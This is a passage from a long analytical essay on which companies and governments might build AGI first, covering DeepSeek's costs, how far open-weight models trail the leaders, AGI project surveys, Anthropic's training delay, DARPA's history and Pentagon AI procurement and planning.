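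The $5.576 million covers only the official training run. DeepSeek says in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and the experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the chips. At around $30,000 each, 2,048 H800s would cost about $60 million. High-Flyer had also bought some 10,000 older Nvidia chips before American export controls came into force.

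At the companies that Denain and Wu studied, the final training run took between 9.6 and 22.6 percent of research compute. If the same was true of DeepSeek, a rough estimate of its total cost, including the missing research costs, is about $25 million to $58 million. That is still very cheap by OpenAI's standards, so DeepSeek was efficient, but the full cost was probably several times the number in the headlines.

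DeepSeek also benefited from following other developers. Denain and Wu explain that a company behind the frontier can read the leaders' papers, train on text that their models produce, or learn from their success that something is possible. It can then skip many of the failed experiments. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to copy its abilities, and Quartz reports that American companies make similar accusations against DeepSeek. These savings help a small developer come second, but they can't help it build the first AGI, because it would then have no developer ahead of it to learn from.

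DeepSeek's behaviour since then suggests that efficiency wasn't enough. In 2024 Liang said that money "has never been the problem", and blamed the bans on exporting advanced chips to China. By May 2026 he was asking investors for money and telling them that China's biggest gap with the United States was in resources, according to Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The remark comes from a transcript that leaked in July, as Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) notes. Because Liang was raising money, he had a motive to emphasise what it can buy, but he also acted on what he said.

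DeepSeek is becoming a large organisation to keep up, as OpenAI did before it. In October it raised nearly $16 billion from Chinese technology companies and state-backed institutions, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Compute was the main priority for the money, and the company is reportedly building a large data centre in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026)). It plans to at least double every department, and one team leader advertised about 150 jobs, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

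### How far behind the cheaper developers are

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones depend on the test.

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Cyber capabilities, UK AI Security Institute | 4–7 months |
| Cyber capabilities, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

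The four-month average comes from Epoch AI, which also put the gap at 8 points on its index. At the usual rate of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the four-month figure may understate how far behind open models are. The comparison of public and private benchmarks comes from *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post that used 17 tests. Developers can't easily tune a model for a test they haven't seen, so the longer lag on private benchmarks is probably more accurate. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give the two estimates for cyber capabilities.

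Stanford HAI goes further, saying that the distance between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". It also cites Olmo 3.1, a model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, as comparable on several benchmarks to xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. Calling them comparable is generous, since an Olmo 3 model scored 78 percent on a 2025 mathematics competition and Grok 4 scored about 93 percent, so Olmo got about three times as many questions wrong.

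The low cost of staying only several months behind is more surprising. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 leads the open models on Epoch's cyber index, spent about $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025. OpenAI had spent about 23 times as much in 2024. The extra money seems to have bought OpenAI a lead of less than a year. That would be a poor return in most industries, but a lead of a few months is enough to win a race to build AGI first.

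It also means that developers that spend less could win if the leaders stopped. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused for ten months and the others didn't, a company with a small fraction of their compute might catch up. But it would probably slow down too, because it would have no new models from the leaders to learn from.

Of the five developers in the compute table, only Meta's laboratory began inside a large company. The other four started small, as did DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. This is good evidence that a small group can found the organisation that builds AGI. But none of the five in the table was still small when it trained a frontier model of the current generation.

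### When AI does the research

Automated research could make up for a small team's lack of staff, but the leading developers are automating their work too. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month.

Once AI systems can do research, a project with more chips can run more researchers. Suppose, for illustration, that a project's speed is proportional to √(*R* × *K*), where *R* is the number of researchers and *K* is the number of chips. If AI systems do all the research, each project can run researchers in proportion to its chips, so its speed becomes proportional to *K* alone. Projects that had more chips per human researcher would gain relative to the others.

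| Project | People | Chips | Speed with human researchers | Speed with AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Small team with a rich backer | 10 | 500,000 | 7% | 50% |
| Small team alone | 10 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Automation helps a small team with a rich backer a great deal, because the team lacked people. It hurts an independent small team, because a large company can now add a thousand AI researchers for every one the team can run. Discovery Loop, with Google behind it, resembles the backed team, while Yudkowsky's basement team is an independent one.

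The number of AI agents doing research could be very large. Epoch estimated that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents running frontier models at once. If Google kept its quarter of the world's compute and used all of it for agents, it could run at least 8 million.

The example favours small teams by assuming that every project has equally good AI researchers. It also assumes that researchers and chips contribute equally. If progress depends mainly on experiments, extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, which again favours organisations that own a lot of chips.

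A small team's best hope is that AI researchers discover how to train AGI with very little compute, which would let many more organisations train it. But a large company running millions of AI researchers would be more likely to make this discovery, and could use the method at once. To build AGI first, the small team would have to find the method and finish training before anyone else found it.

Governments might gain more than small teams from automated AI research. AI systems that do research don't draw salaries, so federal pay limits would no longer be a problem. A state that had enough chips and permission to use a leading model could start a serious project without hiring many of the people who now work at OpenAI or Anthropic. For now, though, it would have to get both from the companies it wanted to beat.

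## What technology companies say they want and whom they hire

A company can own a million chips and never build AGI if it uses them only to sell advertising or improve its shopping app. Predicting who will build AGI first therefore requires knowing which companies are trying to. Executives' remarks, job adverts, hires and acquisitions are all evidence of this, but some are much more informative than others.

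The strength of a sign that a company is aiming at AGI depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign would be if the company were aiming at AGI than if it weren't. Suppose we start with a 30 percent chance that a company is aiming at AGI, or odds of 3 to 7, and it then advertises for an expert in general-purpose learning systems. Plenty of companies that only want a better product would post the same advert, so it might be only 1.5 times more likely from a company aiming at AGI. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 4.5 to 7, or about 39 percent. If the company instead buys an AGI laboratory, which might be 6 times more likely if it is aiming at AGI, the odds become 18 to 7, or about 72 percent.

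Weak signs can add up, but only if they are independent. Three independent adverts would raise the estimate to 59 percent. If all three come from one hiring drive, the second and third add very little evidence, and the estimate should stay close to 39 percent.

These estimates are only about what a company wants. DARPA wanted something like AGI in the 1980s and came nowhere near it.

### What outsiders could know about Google by 2014

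Goetz thought Google was different from IBM and Microsoft because it acted as if its goal was to develop AI. Its co-founder Larry Page, whose father was a professor of computer science and artificial intelligence (Academy of Achievement, *Larry Page*), had been talking this way for years. In October 2000, when Google was two years old, he told the Academy of Achievement that AI "would be the ultimate version of Google" (Fortune, 2025). In a talk at Stanford in May 2002, he said Google would fulfil its mission only when its search engine was "AI-complete" (O'Reilly, *Artificial Intelligence*). Computer scientists use this term for a problem as hard as building a generally intelligent machine.

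Page went further in February 2007, at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. He said that human DNA, which has to include the instructions for a brain, takes up only about 600 megabytes when compressed. He guessed that the brain's algorithms were therefore not very complicated, and that AI would need a lot of computation more than clever algorithms (Modha, *Google and AI*, 2007). According to a transcript in the mailing-list post *Google Founder* (2007), he also said that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence", but that very few people anywhere were working on it.

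These remarks leave some doubt about what Page meant by AI. He described it as a search engine that could give the perfect answer to any question. Such a machine would need general intelligence, but a company can also cite this distant goal to explain why it wants small, near-term improvements to its search results.

Other senior people at Google described more modest aims. Craig Silverstein, its technology director, told an interviewer that one goal was to make a computer as smart as a reference librarian (Language Log). Peter Norvig, its director of research and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, also concentrated on particular tasks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009), he and two colleagues argued that simple methods with huge amounts of text worked better for translation and speech recognition than elaborate theories of language. They meant this as advice for building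 language software, not as a route to a general mind. Today's frontier models also learn from huge amounts of text, so work with modest aims could still have led towards AGI.

People outside Google disagreed about its intentions. John Battelle, who had written a book about the company, had suggested that AI might emerge in its network through sheer computation, and in *Larry Page on AI* (2007) he linked Page's talk to that idea. Michael Nielsen, in *Question for Marc Andreessen*, noted that AI was becoming commercially useful. He thought a historian fifty years later might conclude that companies such as Google and eBay had been directing more and more of the world's resources towards AI without seeing it that way themselves.

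Goetz made a similar point in a footnote to *I know when the Singularity will occur*. He thought that trying to dominate search would look about the same as trying to build the first superintelligent AI. If so, Google's servers, scanned books and stores of data had a likelihood ratio of about 1, and outsiders could learn almost nothing from them about which of the two Google was trying to do.

Google's hires gave outsiders more evidence of its aims. In December 2012 it appointed Ray Kurzweil, an inventor best known for predicting that machines would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. His job was to help Google's software understand language, though hiring him looked like a clear sign of ambition. According to Slashdot's summary of a February 2014 Guardian interview, Kurzweil wanted a computer to read tens of billions of pages, far more than the 200 million that Watson, IBM's quiz-playing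 system, had read. A search company would have good reason to want this even if it had no interest in AGI.

In March 2013 Google bought a tiny company belonging to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. One commenter under Goetz's post thought Google was most likely to build AGI, mainly because it had hired Hinton and Andrew Ng, another leading researcher. But the same commenter had heard that neural networks had improved Google's speech recognition by about 20 percent, which was reason enough to hire them. Ng later left Google and joined the Chinese search company Baidu in 2014, and Ilya Sutskever, one of Hinton's two students, left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI.

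Another commenter expected Google to build "Watson on steroids", a system that would seem superhuman because it drew on so much human knowledge, but would be worse than people at solving new problems. This describes early chatbots fairly well. It also matches Kurzweil's account of his work more closely than the idea of a secret AGI programme does.

Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 was much stronger evidence. Google reportedly paid between $400 million and $650 million for a company that had almost nothing to sell and said openly that it wanted to "solve intelligence". The terms of the sale make it less likely that Google wanted only to hire DeepMind's researchers or to keep them from Facebook, which had also been interested. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, said Google had agreed that his team would continue its research into general AI, according to the website Keep the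 Future Human. Google would have had little reason to agree to this if it wanted only better advertising software.

By early 2014, an outsider could be fairly confident that Google owned a laboratory trying to build AGI. It was much less clear whether Google as a whole shared this aim, because accepting DeepMind's condition committed only DeepMind.

### Counting the projects

DeepMind was one of many AGI projects at the time. Seth Baum (2017) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to list them all in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. He searched technical surveys, eight years of a specialist journal, seven years of conference papers and the web, and found 45 active projects in 30 countries.

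Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, repeated the exercise with a wider search that added Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had published any update, even a blog post, in the previous three years. They found 72 active projects, but most of the apparent growth since 2017 came from the better search, because applying the new method to 2017 raised that year's total from 45 to 70.

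The table gives their figures by type of institution. A few projects belonged to two types, so the columns add up to slightly more than the number of projects.

| Institution | 2017, recounted | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Private company | 32 | 39 |
| University | 21 | 15 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 7 |

Most of the projects were tiny. Thirty had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. Only four had roughly 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI and two Swiss-based attempts to simulate a brain, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain.

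Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded each project's stated goals. Thirty-eight projects listed benefiting humanity and 26 listed advancing knowledge, with some naming both. Although 45 projects belonged to for-profit companies, only three projects listed profit as a goal. The researchers counted only explicit statements and warned that this probably understated the desire for profit. Mission statements can therefore reveal little about an organisation's motives.

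Nine projects had military links, in most cases because a research agency such as DARPA had paid for basic science at a university. The couple of exceptions included Cyc, a long-running attempt to give computers common sense, which had analysed terrorism for American defence agencies. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public evidence that any military was pursuing AGI for a major strategic purpose, though they noted that such a project might well be secret.

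The surveys leave out many deep learning groups, which is an important weakness for anyone trying to predict a winner. So many groups were working on deep learning, the use of large neural networks, that Fitzgerald and colleagues included only those that explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. They excluded Google Brain, which they judged to be mainly interested in narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks. But Google Brain's researchers had helped invent the transformer, which did more for general AI than most of the 72 listed projects.

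Even so, the 2020 list captured the later leaders reasonably well. Of the five developers with the most compute at the end of 2025, three were on it in some form, as DeepMind, OpenAI and a Facebook project called CommAI. The other two, Anthropic and xAI, didn't yet exist. Size was also a useful but limited clue. Two of the four large projects became leading developers, but the other two, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, ended in 2023 and 2024 without coming close to AGI.

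The list was also a poor guide to which large companies would later start AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully for such projects at Amazon, Apple, Alibaba, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none, but Amazon had an AGI team by 2023.

There doesn't seem to be a later count of the same kind. PitchBook (2024) tracked venture capital deals in AGI research from 2018 to 2024, but those deals don't include research at universities or work that Google or Microsoft fund themselves. Anyone running a new survey would also have trouble deciding whom to include, because so many companies now describe their work as AGI.

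### The units of 2025 and 2026

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) noted that by May 2023 several leading AI companies had become more explicit about wanting AGI. The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) lists DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies founded to build it, and adds that Meta and Microsoft are now on similar paths.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in January 2024 that the company wanted to build general intelligence. In June 2025 Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, to run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. The investment, the hire and the very large pay packages Meta offered researchers that summer were much stronger evidence that it was serious about this goal than the unit's name was.

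Microsoft's earlier agreement with OpenAI stopped it from pursuing AGI on its own. The companies removed this restriction in late October 2025, and little more than a week later Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind. A company with no interest in AGI would have had no reason to negotiate for this right or to act on it so quickly. Microsoft might still have wanted the team mainly as insurance in case OpenAI became a less reliable partner.

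Amazon's AGI team is weaker evidence. Amazon set it up in 2023 under the former chief scientist of Alexa, its voice assistant, and the team's work included models for Alexa and for Amazon's cloud customers. Amazon later opened a separate AGI lab in San Francisco under David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI. Luan estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). If he was right, hiring a few of those people is better evidence of a company's intentions than hiring many ordinary engineers.

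Google DeepMind advertised in April 2025 for a research scientist to study what comes after AGI, including the path to superintelligence and machine consciousness. The advert adds almost no evidence that DeepMind aims to build AGI, because that was already well known. It is slightly better evidence that DeepMind expects AGI within years rather than decades, because a company that expects this is more likely to pay for such research. But one salary is a small expense for Google, and the advert attracted publicity, so DeepMind might have placed it anyway.

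A company's choice of words is a poor guide to its position in the race. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI". According to Keep the Future Human, he had not explicitly said that he wanted to build it. Anthropic's models are far ahead of Amazon's, although its vocabulary would make it seem the less ambitious company.

### Why Hassabis changed jobs

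On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. In a message to staff, reproduced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis wrote that he had worked towards AGI all his life and now felt it was "close at hand". He wanted time to think about the larger picture and to influence what happened next. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

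Axios called the upheaval at Google, which included Jeff Dean's departure on the same day, the clearest institutional evidence yet that the people building AI saw something extraordinary coming. That interpretation takes the announcement largely at face value. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported less flattering circumstances. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed its original June launch. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, had left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, whom Google had brought back in 2024, had gone to OpenAI. Alphabet's shares fell about 5 percent on the news.

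A laboratory head who expected AGI very soon might step back to deal with its consequences, or might want to keep control of the laboratory. A company whose flagship model was late might want a new manager even if AGI were decades away. The move is therefore weak evidence that AGI is near, with a likelihood ratio not far from 1. We learn more from it about how Google is organised. Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and doesn't have the title of chief executive, so the laboratory that once negotiated for its independence is now more closely tied to the rest of the company.

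According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave his team free to make choices that weren't purely in a company's financial interests. He had spent 27 years at Google, so he presumably knew how often it chose what to build for financial reasons. Still, Google's backing for Discovery Loop suggests that it wanted this research done, even if by somebody else.

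### Is it all marketing?

Companies have reasons to exaggerate their interest in AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued in *AI's False Gods* (2025) that the promise of AGI is central to how AI firms attract investment. As long as AGI seems close, investors have a reason to keep paying for data centres that today's products might not justify. Governments also become less willing to regulate, because they think somebody else will build AGI if their own companies don't. The institute thought that warnings about human extinction had the same effect, since they make AI seem enormously powerful.

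Some evidence supports this view. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects and found another 39 that claimed to be working on AGI but showed little or no sign of it. They suspected that some had adopted the label to attract attention. AI Now also points to an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. By that definition, a company that says it wants AGI is saying only that it wants very profitable AI.

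Talk of AGI can also help companies recruit. Many researchers would rather work on what Hassabis calls a pivotal moment in human history than on a better advertising system, so a company that wants better advertising may find it useful to mention AGI.

The objection has become stronger as AGI has become more fashionable. Bloomberg Government's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes how AGI went from a fringe idea to a rallying cry that guides the leading laboratories' research and marketing. By July 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman was saying that humanity was already "in the singularity". Suppose that in 2007 half of the companies aiming at AGI said they were, and a tenth of the others said the same. Such a statement would have had a likelihood ratio of 5, raising a 30 percent estimate that a company was aiming at AGI to 68 percent. If 95 percent of companies aiming at AGI and 80 percent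 of the others say so today, the ratio is only about 1.2, and the same statement raises the estimate to 34 percent. Outsiders may therefore have learned more from Page's vague remarks in 2007 than they can from much bolder claims now.

The best reply is that companies have done expensive things that make little sense as publicity. Such spending is convincing only if it exceeds what a company would spend if it didn't care about AGI. Today's data centres are weak evidence because they also earn money from chatbots and coding tools. Google's support for DeepMind before ChatGPT is stronger evidence. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year Alphabet forgave about £1.1 billion of its debts. DeepMind did save Google some money, for example by reducing the electricity needed to cool its data centres, and its victories at Go were excellent publicity. Even so, a company that cared only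 about its next product seems unlikely to spend so much for so long on a research laboratory.

AI Now reports a survey of nearly 500 researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a reason to doubt that the companies would succeed, but it does little to support the marketing objection, which is that they aren't really trying. The survey also predates AI's proofs of some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics.

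Altman could believe what he says about AGI and still say it partly because OpenAI needs money. Whether executives exaggerate hardly matters for predicting who builds AGI first, as long as the money they raise goes into larger models and more research.

However, a company's sincere and expensive commitment to a technology can still fail or fade, so it isn't a reliable guide to the future. In 2021 Facebook changed its name to Meta because Zuckerberg believed that people would soon work and socialise in virtual worlds. That prediction was wrong, the division responsible has since lost more than $60 billion, and the company has shifted its attention to AI.

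### When a company chooses to wait

Companies may also want AGI without wanting to build it as fast as possible. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any other project that shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI has not had to give anything up to keep this promise so far, and it can decide for itself whether a rival qualifies. Suleyman said in 2025 that Microsoft rejected the idea of a race to AGI, but this was easy to say because Microsoft's own models were behind.

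Anthropic has gone further. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

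This is more persuasive than a promise, because Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the time and had just sold shares to the public. If METR's latest doubling time held, a rival that kept going would extend its time horizon by about 30 percent in those six weeks.

The delay probably sets Anthropic back less than it seems, because the company is continuing its smaller-scale research and can use the time to prepare a better training run. In "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If that is roughly right, Anthropic gave up very little, so the delay is weak evidence that it would let a competitor win. Waiting also helps Anthropic's reputation, since it presents itself as unusually careful.

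The 14-day rule could matter more over time, because it applies to every new frontier model. If Anthropic trains four a year, its researchers will spend eight weeks working with an older model while they wait for permission to use the new one. Each delay will set them back further as AI does more of the research, since a better model then speeds up work on its successor. If OpenAI and Google don't adopt a similar rule, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep the rule when breaking it would help most.

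## What the US government says it wants and whom it hires

A pause by Anthropic would help the US government build AGI first only if the government were trying to build it. The US military has funded some very ambitious AI research since the 1980s, but its current public plans mostly involve using models that companies have trained.

### DARPA's attempts at machine intelligence

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, came closest to running an AGI project with the Strategic Computing Initiative of 1983 to 1993. Japan had recently announced a national effort to build intelligent computers, and American officials feared falling behind. DARPA's planners wanted machines that could see, understand speech and reason. They also promised the Army a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic co-pilot and the Navy a system for managing battles.

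DARPA's managers disagreed about how to develop the technology. Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, wanted to develop general-purpose chips and software first and apply them later. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted demonstrations that would impress Congress. By 1987 the Army's test vehicle could follow a road at about 13 miles an hour, but it made mistakes when there were shadows or the light changed. A new head of the computing office then cut the AI budget sharply, and most of the remaining effort went into faster computers.

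This looks like the official impatience that Yudkowsky complained about in 2011, but patience wouldn't have saved the programme, because the learning methods behind today's models need far more computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. DARPA-funded AI research did produce a useful planning program, DART, which the military used to schedule transport around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. DARPA officials later said the savings had repaid 30 years of spending on AI.

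DARPA tried again in the 2000s. It paid the research institute SRI International to lead about 300 researchers in building CALO, an office assistant that would learn from its user. SRI turned part of this work into a company called Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Another programme, Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures, was closer to AGI in its aims. DARPA asked several teams to design a complete artificial mind based on psychology and neuroscience, but ended the programme after the design stage.

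SyNAPSE, which began in 2008, was a hardware programme. DARPA wanted an electronic system with 10 billion artificial neurons and 100 trillion connections, roughly the scale of a mammal's brain. The system had to fit into two litres and run on one kilowatt. Dharmendra Modha, who had blogged about Larry Page's 2007 talk on AI, led the team at IBM. In 2014 the team announced TrueNorth, a chip with a million neurons and 256 million connections that used about 70 milliwatts.

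Ten thousand TrueNorth chips would have met SyNAPSE's target for neurons using only 700 watts. Meeting the target for connections would have taken about 390,000 chips and 27 kilowatts. Even a complete system would have had no software resembling a mind to run, because SyNAPSE was not designed to find out how brains produce intelligence. TrueNorth mostly ran small networks trained on other computers.

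IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research office, funded a more direct study of the brain in the hope of finding better learning algorithms. Its MICrONS programme mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 500 million connections. The map, published in 2025, was a great achievement in neuroscience, but it has not so far changed how anyone trains a frontier model.

| Programme | Years | Approximate cost | Was general intelligence the goal? |
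|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983–1993 | $1 billion | Loosely, through military applications |
| CALO | 2003–2008 | $150 million, reportedly | No, an assistant that could learn |
| SyNAPSE | from 2008 | $100 million | No, brain-like hardware |
| MICrONS (IARPA) | from 2016 | $100 million | No, better learning algorithms |
| AI Next | from 2018 | more than $2 billion | Partly, across many separate projects |

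AI Next was a set of DARPA programmes to address weaknesses in the AI of the time. One tried to give machines the common sense of a young child, and another tried to let them keep learning without forgetting earlier skills. These abilities would matter in an AGI, but DARPA never combined the programmes into an attempt to build one.

DARPA sometimes chose the right idea. In 2009 it started a small programme on deep learning, three years before a neural network won an image recognition contest and persuaded most of the field that the method worked. The programme funded researchers including Yann LeCun, later Meta's chief AI scientist. Google and Facebook then put far more money into deep learning than DARPA had.

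DARPA's structure makes it hard for the agency to do what those companies did. It has no laboratories of its own and only a couple of hundred staff. Its programme managers usually stay for three to five years and pay outside teams to try something difficult. This is a good way to test many ideas, but a frontier developer has to keep the same researchers and computers working on one line of models for years.

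By 2023 DARPA was building on AI companies' models. Its AI Cyber Challenge offered prizes for systems that could find and repair software flaws, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI gave the competitors access to their models.

### Why officials seemed unconcerned in 2021

For a long time, the government also showed little interest in companies that said they were building AGI. The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen raised this in *Why don't governments seem to mind* (Gooen, 2021), a December 2021 post on a forum for effective altruists. He wrote that a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal would certainly attract attention. A company with AGI might be able to hack weapons systems or dominate parts of the economy, yet he saw officials treating AGI developers much like any other exciting AI business. He was writing quickly and warned that he was no expert on government.

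He and his readers considered three explanations. Officials might think the companies were wildly overconfident, might be incompetent, or might expect AGI to arrive so gradually that no company would gain a dominant lead.

One commenter thought governments seemed surprisingly relaxed about companies' ambitious plans, of which AGI was only an extreme case. Companies were also planning to colonise Mars, replace national currencies and produce almost free energy from nuclear fusion. Another commenter replied that governments did pay attention to the parts that already affected them. They bought SpaceX's rockets and worried about tax evasion through cryptocurrency, but ignored Mars colonies that would probably never exist.

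This reply fits the government's later behaviour best. Officials were already paying attention to AI in March 2021, when a commission created by Congress published a report of more than 700 pages on AI and national security. But they mostly ignored the claim that a company would soon build AGI, and began to take it more seriously after they saw ChatGPT. If they had simply been incompetent, their attitude should have changed more slowly. Gooen himself had warned that official indifference, particularly in the United States, could end quickly.

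Mark Beall, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, wrote in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* (2025) that many officials still didn't know that AGI might come soon, or didn't believe it. He put some of the blame on people who worried about AGI, many of whom had avoided talking to Washington because they feared that alerted officials would speed up the race.

### Buying the latest models

The Pentagon's current strategy is to get companies' models to its staff as quickly as possible. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department would become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not mention AGI. The administration has called the department the Department of War since 2025, although only Congress can formally change its name.

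Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single leader who had to show results to the project's first users within six months. They include AI agents for planning campaigns, better combat simulations, experiments with swarms of machines and a faster way to turn intelligence into weapons. All seven projects apply AI rather than train a frontier model.

Hegseth wrote that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". The Pentagon's AI office therefore had to arrange with its suppliers to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. He made this a main criterion for future purchases. For computing power, he planned to use the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into American AI.

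Hegseth also praised competition between small teams, rather than central planning, as the engine of America's commercial success in AI. His teams have a different job from those in the 2011 debate, though the argument for them sounds similar. They find military uses for a model that a large company has already spent billions of dollars developing.

The memo refers to classified annexes, so there could be a secret project that its public text doesn't mention. But it would be odd for Hegseth to depend on the companies' release dates if he expected the military to have its own frontier models soon.

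The contracts follow the same approach. In summer 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI separate agreements worth up to $200 million each to develop AI agents and other tools for military work. These sums are small for the companies. $200 million would have covered less than two days of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. The Pentagon gets access and technical help under the agreements, but no power to decide what the companies train next.

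GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives military, civilian and contractor staff access to commercial chatbots. Executive Gov lists Google's Gemini, xAI's models and OpenAI's ChatGPT as the choices. They don't include models from Anthropic, which has been in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon counted more than a million different users in the first two months, out of about three million people with access, but that count includes anyone who tried the service once.

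In 2024 the Air Force's research laboratory launched its own experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, for work on unclassified networks. The laboratory didn't train a frontier model for it. The Air Force has since moved to retire NIPRGPT and chosen GenAI.mil, which offers commercial products that the military buys.

### A committee that plans for AGI

Congress has gone further than the Pentagon in naming AGI as something to prepare for. In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" (Rounds (2025)). The final law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), dropped AGI from the committee's name but kept it in the committee's duties. Congress passed it in December 2025 as part of the annual defence policy act.

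The law required the defence secretary to set up the committee by April 1, 2026. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, so DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the members "top brass". They can change budgets and military doctrine, but they wouldn't be the obvious choice to design an AI system.

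The committee must forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing it, and write a policy for adopting and controlling it. It must also plan defences against an enemy's use of AGI and work out how commanders could override AI systems. The infrastructure mentioned in the law is what the military would need to deploy advanced AI. The law doesn't require the committee to build AGI or even to consider whether the department should.

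The committee must meet at least every three months, so it has met at least twice if the department kept to the timetable. Its first report is due on January 31, 2027, and the unclassified part must be public. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether its members have made serious plans or only held the required meetings. The committee is supposed to look at several time horizons, but its legal authority ends on December 31, 2027.

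In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Pat Harrigan, a member of the House Armed Services Committee, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" inside the Pentagon's AI office. Most of its work would be war games, emergency plans and ways of protecting model weights from theft. One clause would also make the office assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI, a question the law leaves out. The study would cover the project's size, location, staff and chain of command.

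Harrigan's amendment would have required a study, not a project. It is some evidence that no such project existed in June 2026, since a member of the committee that oversees the military would have less reason to ask for a study of something already under way. The evidence is weak because the Pentagon tells only a few members of Congress about its most secret programmes.

### The Genesis Mission

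The Energy Department has come closer than the Pentagon to training large models of its own. President Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department is connecting the supercomputers and data of its 17 national laboratories in a single platform. Researchers will use it to run AI agents and train "scientific foundation models", large models that learn from data such as chemical structures or the results of fusion experiments.

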